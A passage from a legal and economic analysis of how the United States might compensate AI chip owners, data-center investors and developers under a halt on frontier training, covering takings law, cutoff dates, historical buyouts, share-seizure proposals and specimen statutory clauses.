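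The firm now expects a profit of $1.8 billion, but only because taxpayers expect to pay $4 billion. Together they expect to lose $2.2 billion, not counting any danger from the models trained on the cluster. A partial refund would also lead the firm to build if it covered more than 55% of the cost. Without compensation, the firm would build only if the chance of a ban were below about 23%, whereas with a full refund it would build unless a ban were certain.

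A cutoff date can remove most of this incentive. Suppose Congress promises to refund only what firms spent before a certain date. A firm that has not started by then again expects a return of $7.8 billion, so it does not build. For a firm that has already started, whether to finish depends on how much it still has to spend. The table assumes a half-built cluster has no resale value. It leaves out the refund for earlier spending, which the firm would get after a ban whether or not it finished.

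| Spent before the cutoff | Left to spend | Expected return if later spending is not refunded | Expected return if later spending is refunded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10 billion | $7.8 billion, so it does not start | $11.8 billion, so it builds |
| $2 billion | $8 billion | $7.8 billion, so it stops | $11 billion, so it finishes |
| $4 billion | $6 billion | $7.8 billion, so it finishes | $10.2 billion, so it finishes |

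Paying for earlier spending does much less harm. When the chance of a ban was 5%, the firm expected a return of $12.35 billion without compensation and would have built anyway. A refund for that period costs taxpayers money but changes few decisions, mainly those about projects that were barely profitable. This is a reason to put the cutoff near the time a ban became a serious possibility. Michelman's test supports a similar date, because people who invested before then had the least warning.

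Congress should also announce the date only after it has passed, or firms will hurry to spend before it arrives. And firms have to believe that Congress will not move it. Kaplow notes that if a government keeps making payments it said it would not make, people come to expect them. If Congress moved the date once to help a large developer, the next firm would plan on Congress moving it again.

### How well investors can judge the risk

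The example depends on the firm's estimate of the chance of a ban, and Lee doubts that owners can make such estimates. He thinks few could tell a 15% chance of a taking from a 25% chance, a difference that decides whether the firm in this example would build if it expected no compensation. If firms cannot judge the risk that closely, refusing to compensate them may not improve their choices. Lee also notes that the economists who oppose compensation give few real examples of owners who built wastefully because they expected to be paid.

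Lee's argument is less convincing for AI than for land. A homeowner cannot easily learn where the state plans to build a road, but large developers employ people to follow and influence AI policy. Lee also thinks that owners who expect a taking would usually build somewhere else, because compensation generally does not cover the profits they lose while starting again. But a national ban would leave them no safe site in the United States.

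*Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings* (Miceli 2007) presents a model in which, contrary to the result of Blume and colleagues, compensation does not distort investment, because landowners also pay the taxes that fund it. The model might describe a small town where most taxpayers own land. An AI company would pay only a small part of the federal taxes that funded its compensation, so it would still have an incentive to overbuild.

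### When building makes a ban less likely

Blume and colleagues also found that when owners' investments can affect the government's decision, neither full compensation nor zero compensation is generally efficient. Suppose that building the $10 billion cluster lowered the chance of a ban from 40% to 20%, because Congress did not want to strand so much investment. The expected return without compensation would rise to $10.4 billion, and the firm would build to protect itself from the ban.

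Spending on one cluster would probably not change Congress's mind, but the largest companies' combined spending could. Refusing to pay would not stop the companies from trying to become too expensive to shut down. That strategy might be even more effective if the government promised to pay, because each new data center would add to its bill.

Compensation could also affect how carefully officials decide. Blume and colleagues found that extra payment may be necessary if officials suffer from "fiscal illusion," meaning that they ignore costs outside their own budget. Kaplow replies that the benefits usually fall outside that budget too. His reply is especially strong for a halt, because a lower risk of catastrophe brings in no revenue. If Congress had to find $612 billion, it might reject a shutdown worth far more.

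Göller and Hewer, in *Economic Analysis of Taking Rules*, propose a middle course for cases where officials do have fiscal illusion. The government would pay what the property would have been worth if the owner had invested efficiently. If the efficient investment, given the risk of a ban, was a $3 billion cluster, a firm that built a $10 billion one would receive only the value of the smaller cluster. This would discourage overbuilding without a cutoff date, but officials would have to work out the efficient investment for every owner.

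### Companies that warned of the danger

Many voters would have a simpler objection to paying frontier developers. These companies warned the public that their technology might cause a catastrophe, raised money to build it, and would then be compensated because the government acted on that warning.

The economic argument supports this objection. The warnings suggest that the developers could foresee a ban better than most investors. Kaplow also notes that a firm tends to know more than an insurer about the hidden dangers of its own products. A promise of compensation would be worth most to the developers who privately thought their models were the most dangerous, and the government would least want to encourage those developers.

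The developers could answer that stopping alone would have achieved little because their competitors would have continued, and that their warnings were a request for rules that covered everyone. That is a reasonable defense against a charge of hypocrisy, but it does not show that taxpayers should reimburse them for their chips. Developers also gain when their competitors have to stop, and Michelman would count that gain against their claim.

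To avoid discouraging developers from warning about risks, Congress could deny compensation to everyone who trained frontier models after the cutoff date, whatever they had said about the risks. The objection to paying is weaker for landlords and chip lessors, which did not build the models. But they could also read the developers' warnings, and those that signed leases in late 2026 could have charged higher rent to cover the risk of a halt.

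## Writing compensation or a buyout into the statute

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would ban superintelligent AI and pause work on the most advanced models until a new federal department had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists prison terms of up to 20 years and a "corporate death penalty" for companies that break the rules, but it doesn't mention compensation. If Congress passed a halt statute that didn't address compensation, existing law would determine who paid.

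### If the statute says nothing about payment

The Tucker Act lets owners sue the United States for money. Claims above $10,000 go to the Court of Federal Claims, where judges decide them without a jury. Owners have six years to sue, and the Supreme Court held in *John R. Sand & Gravel Co. v. United States* (2008) that courts must enforce this deadline even if the government does not raise it. The Treasury pays awards from the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation with no upper limit, so Congress does not vote on them. If the statute did not address compensation, taxpayers would therefore owe whatever the courts awarded, which for a permanent shutdown could be most of the $612 billion in the middle estimate.

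Because owners can get money later, courts seldom block a taking. In 1973 Congress required bankrupt northeastern railroads to keep running until they could transfer their lines to Conrail, mostly in return for Conrail stock. Creditors objected that the stock might be worth too little. In the *Regional Rail Reorganization Act Cases* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the law because the creditors could sue under the Tucker Act for any shortfall. The Court would not assume that Congress had withdrawn that right unless Congress had clearly said so. A court would probably read a halt statute that does not address compensation the same way.

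Companies that want to fight a halt and also claim compensation for it have to be careful about which suit they file first. The Court of Federal Claims cannot hear a claim if the same company already has a suit over the same facts pending in another court. A developer that first asked a district court to block a halt on free speech grounds might have to finish that case before seeking money, while the six-year limit for filing its compensation claim continued to run.

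Compensation is less certain if the president had no power to issue the order. In the steel seizure case, *Youngstown*, the government argued that the mill owners could wait for compensation. Justice Black answered that earlier cases cast doubt on whether they could recover anything for an unlawful seizure, and he saw this as a reason to return the mills at once. The Federal Circuit still allows takings claims only for actions the government authorized, but it interprets "authorized" broadly. During the pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) barred many evictions, and the Supreme Court found in 2021 that the agency had almost certainly exceeded its powers. In *Darby Development Co. v. United States* (2024), the Federal Circuit nevertheless let landlords seek compensation, because the CDC had acted in good faith within its ordinary duties.

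If a president relied on an overly broad reading of the Defense Production Act to halt training and a court struck down the order a year later, the government might still owe companies compensation for that year. If the president cited no statute, companies would more likely get an injunction but no compensation.

If a city imposed the halt, the owner could sue directly in federal district court, because *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019) ended the rule that owners had to seek compensation in state court first. States are largely immune from suits for money in federal court, so a claim against Ohio, for example, would usually have to go through Ohio's courts. A city has no equivalent of the federal Judgment Fund, and a single data center award could exceed a small city's annual budget.

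### What Congress can fix in advance

Congress cannot reduce the compensation the Constitution requires by writing a low price into the statute. In 1888 it authorized the purchase or condemnation of a lock and dam on the Monongahela River but refused to pay for the owner's right to collect tolls. The Supreme Court held in *Monongahela Navigation Co. v. United States* (1893) that courts, not Congress, decide what compensation is just. If a statute sets prices for chips, an owner with a good takings claim can therefore sue for the difference between the listed price and just compensation.

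A promise to pay can bind the government even if no taking has occurred. The Affordable Care Act said that the government "shall pay" health insurers part of certain losses, and Congress later restricted the funding. In *Maine Community Health Options v. United States* (2020), a dispute over about $12 billion, the Supreme Court held that the insurers could still collect. To keep control of a buyout's cost, Congress would have to make the payments subject to future appropriations. Owners would then trust the offer less and demand more for giving up their claims.

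### Letting the chips keep earning

The cheapest way for a government to reduce the compensation it owes is to let owners keep earning money. If the statute permits inference, owners receive no direct payment and the value of the permission depends on the market, but the government avoids most of its potential liability.

Halting training while permitting inference works only if officials can prevent secret training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how slower network connections could do this. A data center would divide its chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Scher and Thiergart think this would probably take only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see the owner's code.

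They also warn that most verification methods still need years of research, and that better techniques for training across scattered chips could defeat some of them. If that happened, the government might have to switch off clusters it had promised to leave running. The statute should specify in advance what owners would receive in that case, because breaking a promise that they could keep earning inference income would strengthen their claims.

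A phase-in period gives owners time instead of money. Cities have long used phase-ins for billboards, letting owners keep them for a few years after a ban to recover part of their cost. The method suits chips better than buildings. If a chip's earnings fall by a third each year over a five-year life, the first year brings in about 38% of its lifetime earnings and the first two years about 64%. Delaying a shutdown by two years would therefore reduce the loss to owners of new chips to roughly a third of what they would lose in an immediate shutdown.

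During a phase-in, the danger continues, and developers would have a reason to start their largest training runs before the deadline. A phase-in therefore makes more sense for moving chips to monitored sites, or for closing clusters that only run inference, than for frontier training.

### Arbitration over the price

The pesticide law in *Monsanto* required a company that relied on a competitor's test data to offer to pay for them. If the two could not agree on a price, either could demand binding arbitration. A data owner that refused to take part lost its right to payment, and a company that refused to pay lost its pesticide registration. The Supreme Court held that Monsanto had to use this process before it could claim compensation from the government.

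Musser thinks AI regulators should copy the idea. In his reading, the court in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* struck down the Massachusetts tobacco law because the law gave companies no way to claim compensation. An arbitration process would make courts less likely to strike down a whole statute or second-guess the amount awarded in an individual case.

In the pesticide scheme, the competitor that benefited paid the compensation, and the government was liable only for any shortfall. A consolidation order could work the same way. If the owner of a small cluster had to move its chips into another company's building, arbitrators could set the rent, and the chip owner would pay it. If the government ordered a company to delete weights, no private party would gain enough to pay the compensation, so the government would have to pay it.

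Arbitration suits claims over model weights and secret methods, which have no market price and which owners do not want to discuss in open court. It would be slow for thousands of ordinary claims over chips. The pesticide law also gave arbitrators no formula, so they had to choose between basing awards on a share of what the data had cost and basing them on the competitor's gain. A halt statute should specify how to calculate compensation.

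### What earlier buyouts paid

Governments have bought their way out of several industries and assets, and they set the prices in different ways.

| Buyout | Who set the price | Price | Total | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned guns, Australia, 1996–97 | Government price list | Varied by model | About A$320 million | Taxpayers, through a one-time levy |
| Tobacco quotas, United States, 2004 | Congress | $10 per pound, split between owners and growers | About $9.6 billion | Tobacco companies |
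| Television frequencies, United States, 2016–17 | Reverse auction | Varied by station | $10.05 billion | Wireless companies |
| Hard coal plants, Germany, first round, 2020 | Reverse auction | €66,259 per megawatt on average | €317 million | Federal budget |
| Lignite plants, Germany, 2020 | Negotiation | A sum for each company | €4.35 billion | Federal budget |
| Nuclear plants, Germany, 2021 | Negotiation after court rulings | Mainly €33.22 per megawatt-hour of unused allowance | €2.43 billion | Federal budget |

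Together, these sums are far below the cost of shutting down American AI data centers, so they are useful mainly for their methods.

### Price lists and levies

A price list makes payments fast and predictable. Congress could pay owners what each chip cost, minus depreciation. Under five-year straight-line depreciation, the owner of a $30,000 chip would receive $18,000 after two years. Officials could check the invoice and pay within weeks.

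The list would become inaccurate whenever market prices changed. If that two-year-old chip would sell for $24,000 because chips were scarce, its owner would refuse the offer and might sue. If the release of a better chip had cut its price to $10,000, the owner would accept and the government would overpay. Congress could reduce the problem by basing the list on rental prices from a fixed period before the halt.

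The tobacco buyout shows how to choose such a period. Since the 1930s the federal government had limited how much tobacco farmers could sell, and the right to sell a given amount, called a quota, had become valuable. In 2004 Congress ended the system and paid quota owners $7 a pound and growers $3 a pound, in ten annual installments. It based the payments to quota owners on quotas from 2002, so nobody could collect more by acquiring quota once a buyout looked likely.

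Congress probably didn't have to pay for ending the tobacco quota. In 2005 the Federal Circuit held that ending a similar quota for peanuts was not a taking. The tobacco payments helped pass a change that farmers had resisted. The government charged the cost to tobacco manufacturers and importers according to their market shares.

A levy on AI companies could fund compensation for a halt in a similar way, but only if inference continued. Tobacco companies could pay for the quota buyout because they kept selling cigarettes. Suppose the leading developers together earned $100 billion a year from inference. Compensating owners for the full $22 billion loss from a training ban, in equal payments over ten years, would take 2.2% of that revenue. Paying $612 billion for a shutdown over the same period would take 61%, but the shutdown would eliminate the revenue.

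Companies could also challenge a levy by arguing, as Eastern Enterprises did, that Congress was making them pay for a problem they didn't cause. That argument would be weak if the levy applied to future revenue and fell on the developers that benefited from a halt on their rivals. Whether those developers passed the cost on to customers would depend on how much competition remained.

### Reverse auctions for chips

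In a reverse auction, the government is the buyer and accepts the lowest offers. The owners set the price, so officials do not have to know what each plant or chip is worth.

Germany used this method to close hard coal plants. In the first round, in 2020, it offered to pay up to €165,000 for each megawatt of capacity. Owners offered more capacity than the government wanted to buy, and the average price was about 40% of that maximum. Owners who held out for more money risked getting nothing, because the maximum fell in later rounds, to €89,000 by 2023, and the law allowed the government to order the remaining plants to close afterward without compensation.

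The Moorburg plant in Hamburg, one of the first-round winners, had opened only in 2015. Its owner, Vattenfall, gave it up because it was losing money. An auction attracts the assets that owners least want to keep. This saves public money, but the government may pay to close capacity that would have closed anyway.

A chip auction would depend even more on the threat owners face if they don't sell. If they may still run inference, none will sell a chip for less than it can earn that way. Buying the American chips used for training, worth $108 billion in the middle estimate, could then cost close to that much. The purchase would prevent a glut, but most of that benefit would go to the owners of other chips. An auction would therefore be an expensive way to compensate anyone, though a government might still buy some chips to make secret training harder.

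Before a full shutdown, owners would compare the auction price with what they might win in court. An owner that thought it had a 40% chance of winning $100 million for its chips might sell them for a little over $40 million. The auction would work badly if a few large companies owned most of the chips, because each could withhold some to raise the price of the rest. It would also fail if owners didn't expect an unpaid shutdown to follow, and in the United States they would know that a court might order the government to pay.

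### Paying for a promise not to sue

The government can also pay a company to waive its claims. Germany did this with the owners of plants that burned lignite, a soft brown coal. Two companies owned nearly all of the plants, so an auction would have had little competition. The government instead negotiated payments of €2.6 billion to RWE and up to €1.75 billion to LEAG, and the contracts included waivers of lawsuits.

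Critics said the sums were too high because many of the plants would have become unprofitable anyway. The European Commission investigated whether the payments were an unlawful subsidy and did not approve RWE's until December 2023. A company has an advantage in negotiation when it knows what its assets will earn and the government has to guess. American officials would have the same difficulty valuing a developer's model weights.

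Germany settled the nuclear claims only after it lost in court. In 2010 it extended the lives of its nuclear plants, and in 2011, after the Fukushima disaster, it reversed itself and set dates for closing them all by the end of 2022. The Federal Constitutional Court mostly upheld the closures in December 2016, but it found that the government owed something to RWE and Vattenfall, which could not use all the electricity production that a 2002 law had allotted them, and to some owners who had invested in their plants during the few months between the extension and the reversal.

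The court ruled against a first compensation law in 2020. The next year the government agreed to pay four companies €2.43 billion, and they dropped their remaining cases, including Vattenfall's claim before an international arbitration panel. The companies had reportedly hoped for as much as €19 billion.

German property law let the court treat the closures as ordinary regulation and still require payment for the parts that were unfair to particular owners. Under the Takings Clause, an owner usually gets market value or nothing. Congress could copy the German result with a statute that reimburses companies for what they spent in 2025, when the federal government was encouraging them to build, but not for what they spent after the political warnings of 2026.

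A waiver limits the government's exposure more than any other payment design, because an owner that signs can't later sue over the restrictions. It should cover contract and investment treaty claims as well as constitutional ones, since foreign funds have invested in American AI projects. The signed waiver would be a contract that also binds the government, so owners could sue for breach if a later Congress stopped the payments. The main risk is that the companies with the strongest claims would refuse to sign, and one of them could win a ruling that made the owners that signed regret it.

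### Taking half of the companies

Some proposals would give the government ownership instead of making it buy back chips or waivers. In June 2026 Senator Sanders released the text of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would impose a one-time tax on companies with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue. These companies would pay in newly issued shares until the Treasury held 50% of every class of stock.

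Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has 1 billion shares, each worth $1,000. Under the bill, it would issue another billion shares to the Treasury and receive nothing for them. The existing investors would keep their shares, but each share would be worth about $500. The bill has no clause that compensates them for the loss.

The shares would go into a fund, and a seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote the shares. The commission's representatives on company boards could put public safety ahead of profit without breaking their legal duties to shareholders. With half the votes, the commission could not start anything by itself, but it could probably block a training run that needed the board's approval.

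The bill covers data centers, chips and advanced robotics as well as AI models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) reports that it would reach companies from Amazon to Nvidia, which would first have to separate their AI businesses from their other businesses. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the bill is unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress, although some in the industry support the general idea of sharing AI profits with the public.

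The sponsors argue that AI is a public resource because developers trained their models on books, art, journalism and conversations from across society, mostly without permission. A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* estimates that the fund would hold $7 trillion of stock and could start by paying everyone in the country more than $1,000 a year. It adds that if AI companies lose value, the companies, not the government, would bear the losses.

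Ilya Somin, a law professor, argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* that the plan is a taking. He writes that stock is private property and that taking half of it is a "pretty obvious case of confiscation." He rejects the defense that it is a tax, because the government could then take half of someone's house by calling that a tax too. He also thinks the sponsors' argument would apply to nearly everything people make, since nearly all of it depends on inherited knowledge. If developers used creative work illegally, its owners can sue for damages, whereas the bill would send the money to the government.

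Supporters of a tax paid in company shares have a precedent. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* cites a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore its oyster beds. The essay argues that a tax could be collected in shares the same way. The Supreme Court has also said repeatedly that taxes are not takings.

But Chief Justice Roberts pointed out in *Horne*, the raisin case, that the oysters in the earlier case had belonged to the state under Maryland law before anyone harvested them, while raisins are the product of the growers' own labor. The sponsors' claim that AI is a public resource would put AI companies in the position of the oyster packers. Congress probably can't put them there just by declaring AI a public resource, because *Monsanto* held that it cannot simply override property rights created by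 state law. Somin's argument therefore seems stronger, particularly because the shares carry votes, and control over a company is much more than a share of its income. If a court agreed with him and awarded market value, the government would owe roughly what the fund was worth.

The bill would also be a poor way to pay for a halt. If stopping frontier training halved the value of AI companies, the fund would shrink from $7 trillion to $3.5 trillion, and the annual payment would fall from about $1,000 a person to about $500. Voters would therefore have a direct financial interest in more training. In *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) worry that a regulator would face the same conflict and might hesitate to enforce a rule that lowered the price of shares the government owned.

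The government could instead get shares by agreement. Somin considers stakes obtained through subsidies or regulatory pressure legally doubtful but less clearly unconstitutional. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen 2026) reports that Washington already owns stakes in 40 companies. A company that sold shares willingly at a fair price would have no takings claim, but one that sold because officials had threatened its permits might argue that it had no real choice.

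### Buying whole companies, or only the votes

Buying Anthropic and OpenAI outright would cost about $2.8 trillion in the middle estimate. A compulsory purchase is plainly a taking, so the government would know that it had to pay, and courts or negotiators would set the price. The government would get the weights, the staff contracts and the right to stop training. It would also take over the companies' obligations, including Anthropic's $750 billion of computing commitments. Google, Meta and SpaceX could continue training unless a separate law stopped them, and many of the Anthropic and OpenAI researchers might leave to join them.

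In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that if investors abandon the two companies, the government should turn them into something like national laboratories, without generous payments to executives or investors. Anthropic's first-day valuation of about $1.75 trillion in November suggests that investors are not about to abandon it. A halt might cause the collapse in price that this plan needs, but if the government then bought the companies, it would face the rule that it cannot profit from a drop in value caused by its own project.

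Porcaro describes a way for the government to gain control of a company without buying the business. In most companies, a shareholder's votes match its share of the value, so the government would have to pay for at least half of the stock to take control. Anthropic separates votes from value. Its long-term benefit trust holds a single Class T share, which lets the trust appoint a majority of the board. A company belonging to the founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes. Neither share carries any claim on Anthropic's profits or assets.

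If the government seized only those two shares, Porcaro thinks it would have to pay something, because control of Anthropic is valuable, but perhaps far less than the $1.4 trillion valuation the company was then aiming for. The shares have no market price, but their value could be estimated from the premium that buyers pay for control. At the 20% premium assumed in the high estimate for a purchase, control of a $1.4 trillion company would be worth $280 billion. The government would argue that compensation depends on what the owner lost, and that the trust could never have sold its share for close to that much.

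Other shareholders would sue too. Their shares would still exist, and Anthropic's prospectus warns them that the trust may act against their financial interests. Porcaro thinks their claim would therefore be surprisingly weak if the government ran the company much as before, but stronger if it shut the company down. Seizing the votes to halt training would fall between these two cases, because the company could still sell inference but investors had paid mainly for future models. A court could easily treat the seizure and the halt as one plan and ask what it had cost shareholders.

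The idea could extend to other developers. Mark Zuckerberg controls 61% of Meta's votes with about 13% of its stock, and a nonprofit that owns 26% of OpenAI appoints OpenAI's entire board. Meta's controlling shares do carry a claim on profits, so the government would have to pay for that as well. Seizing the votes at any of these companies would be legally untested and would probably happen during an emergency, and the government would not know the price until years later. It would also not restrict companies that rented computing from someone else soon afterward.

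### Specimen clauses for the campus

The following clauses combine the designs that seem least likely to fail. They allow inference, pay cash only to owners whose property a shutdown idles or a deletion order destroys, and let anyone who refuses the offer sue. The percentages are illustrative.

1. No one may carry out a training run above the limit in this act. Owners may use their chips for inference if their networks meet the agency's speed limits.
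2. The training ban begins on the day of enactment. Owners have 180 days to install approved network equipment and monitoring devices. They will own this equipment, and the agency will repay its reasonable cost.
3. The agency may shut down a cluster only if it finds in writing that no available form of monitoring would be enough. It must review that finding every six months.
4. If a shutdown lasts more than 90 days, the agency shall offer chip owners 60% of what the chips cost, after five-year straight-line depreciation. An owner that accepts must deliver the chips to the agency or scrap them. The agency shall offer owners of land, buildings and power equipment 30% of their appraised loss.
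5. These offers cover only property that the owner had acquired, or had a binding duty to buy, before the cutoff date. The cutoff date is the day before congressional leaders published this bill.
6. An owner that accepts an offer must release all claims over the shutdown, including contract and treaty claims. Every lender with a lien on the property must also sign.
7. If the agency orders a developer to disclose a secret or delete its weights, or if an owner disputes an appraisal, three arbitrators will set the price in a closed hearing. Each side will propose one figure, and the arbitrators must choose one of the two.
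8. An owner that rejects an offer may sue under the Tucker Act, after arbitration if clause 7 applies. The six-year deadline does not run during arbitration. Nothing in this act concedes that any order is a taking.
9. The Treasury shall pay accepted offers and arbitration awards from a levy on inference revenue, and from general funds if the levy is not enough.
10. The agency must publish the conditions for lifting the training ban and report to Congress on them every year.

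Under the training ban alone, the owners of the $10 billion campus would lose $1.2 billion in chip value and get back only what they spent on new equipment. If they spent $50 million, the payment would cover about 4% of the loss. They could sue for the rest, but they would probably lose.

A permanent shutdown of the campus would cost $8.5 billion. Suppose the leasing company bought its chips a year earlier for $7.5 billion, and their depreciated cost is now $6 billion. Under clause 4, the company would be offered $3.6 billion for them. The joint venture that owns the buildings and power equipment would lose $2.5 billion and be offered $750 million. The developer that rents the campus would receive nothing for losing its cheap computing, but it would keep its model weights and could run them elsewhere.

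The leasing company might refuse the $3.6 billion, even if the offer is reasonable. It owes its lender $4.5 billion and would be left with nothing if the lender took the whole payment. If it sued instead and won the full $6 billion, the lender would take the first $4.5 billion and the leasing company would keep $1.5 billion. With a 50% chance of winning, the lawsuit would be worth an average of $2.25 billion to the lender and $750 million to the leasing company, before interest and legal costs.

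Clause 6 addresses this conflict by requiring signatures from both the lender and the leasing company. Together they expect $3 billion from a lawsuit, so settling for the $3.6 billion offer would give them an extra $600 million to share. They could agree, for example, on $2.6 billion for the lender and $1 billion for the leasing company. Without the clause, the leasing company would have a strong reason to risk mostly the lender's money on a lawsuit.

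The two offers for the campus total $4.35 billion, or about 51% of its loss. If all owners in the middle estimate accepted offers worth the same share of their losses, a national shutdown would cost the government about $313 billion. That is $68 billion more than the expected cost of fighting the claims in court, but about half of what the government would owe if it lost every claim.
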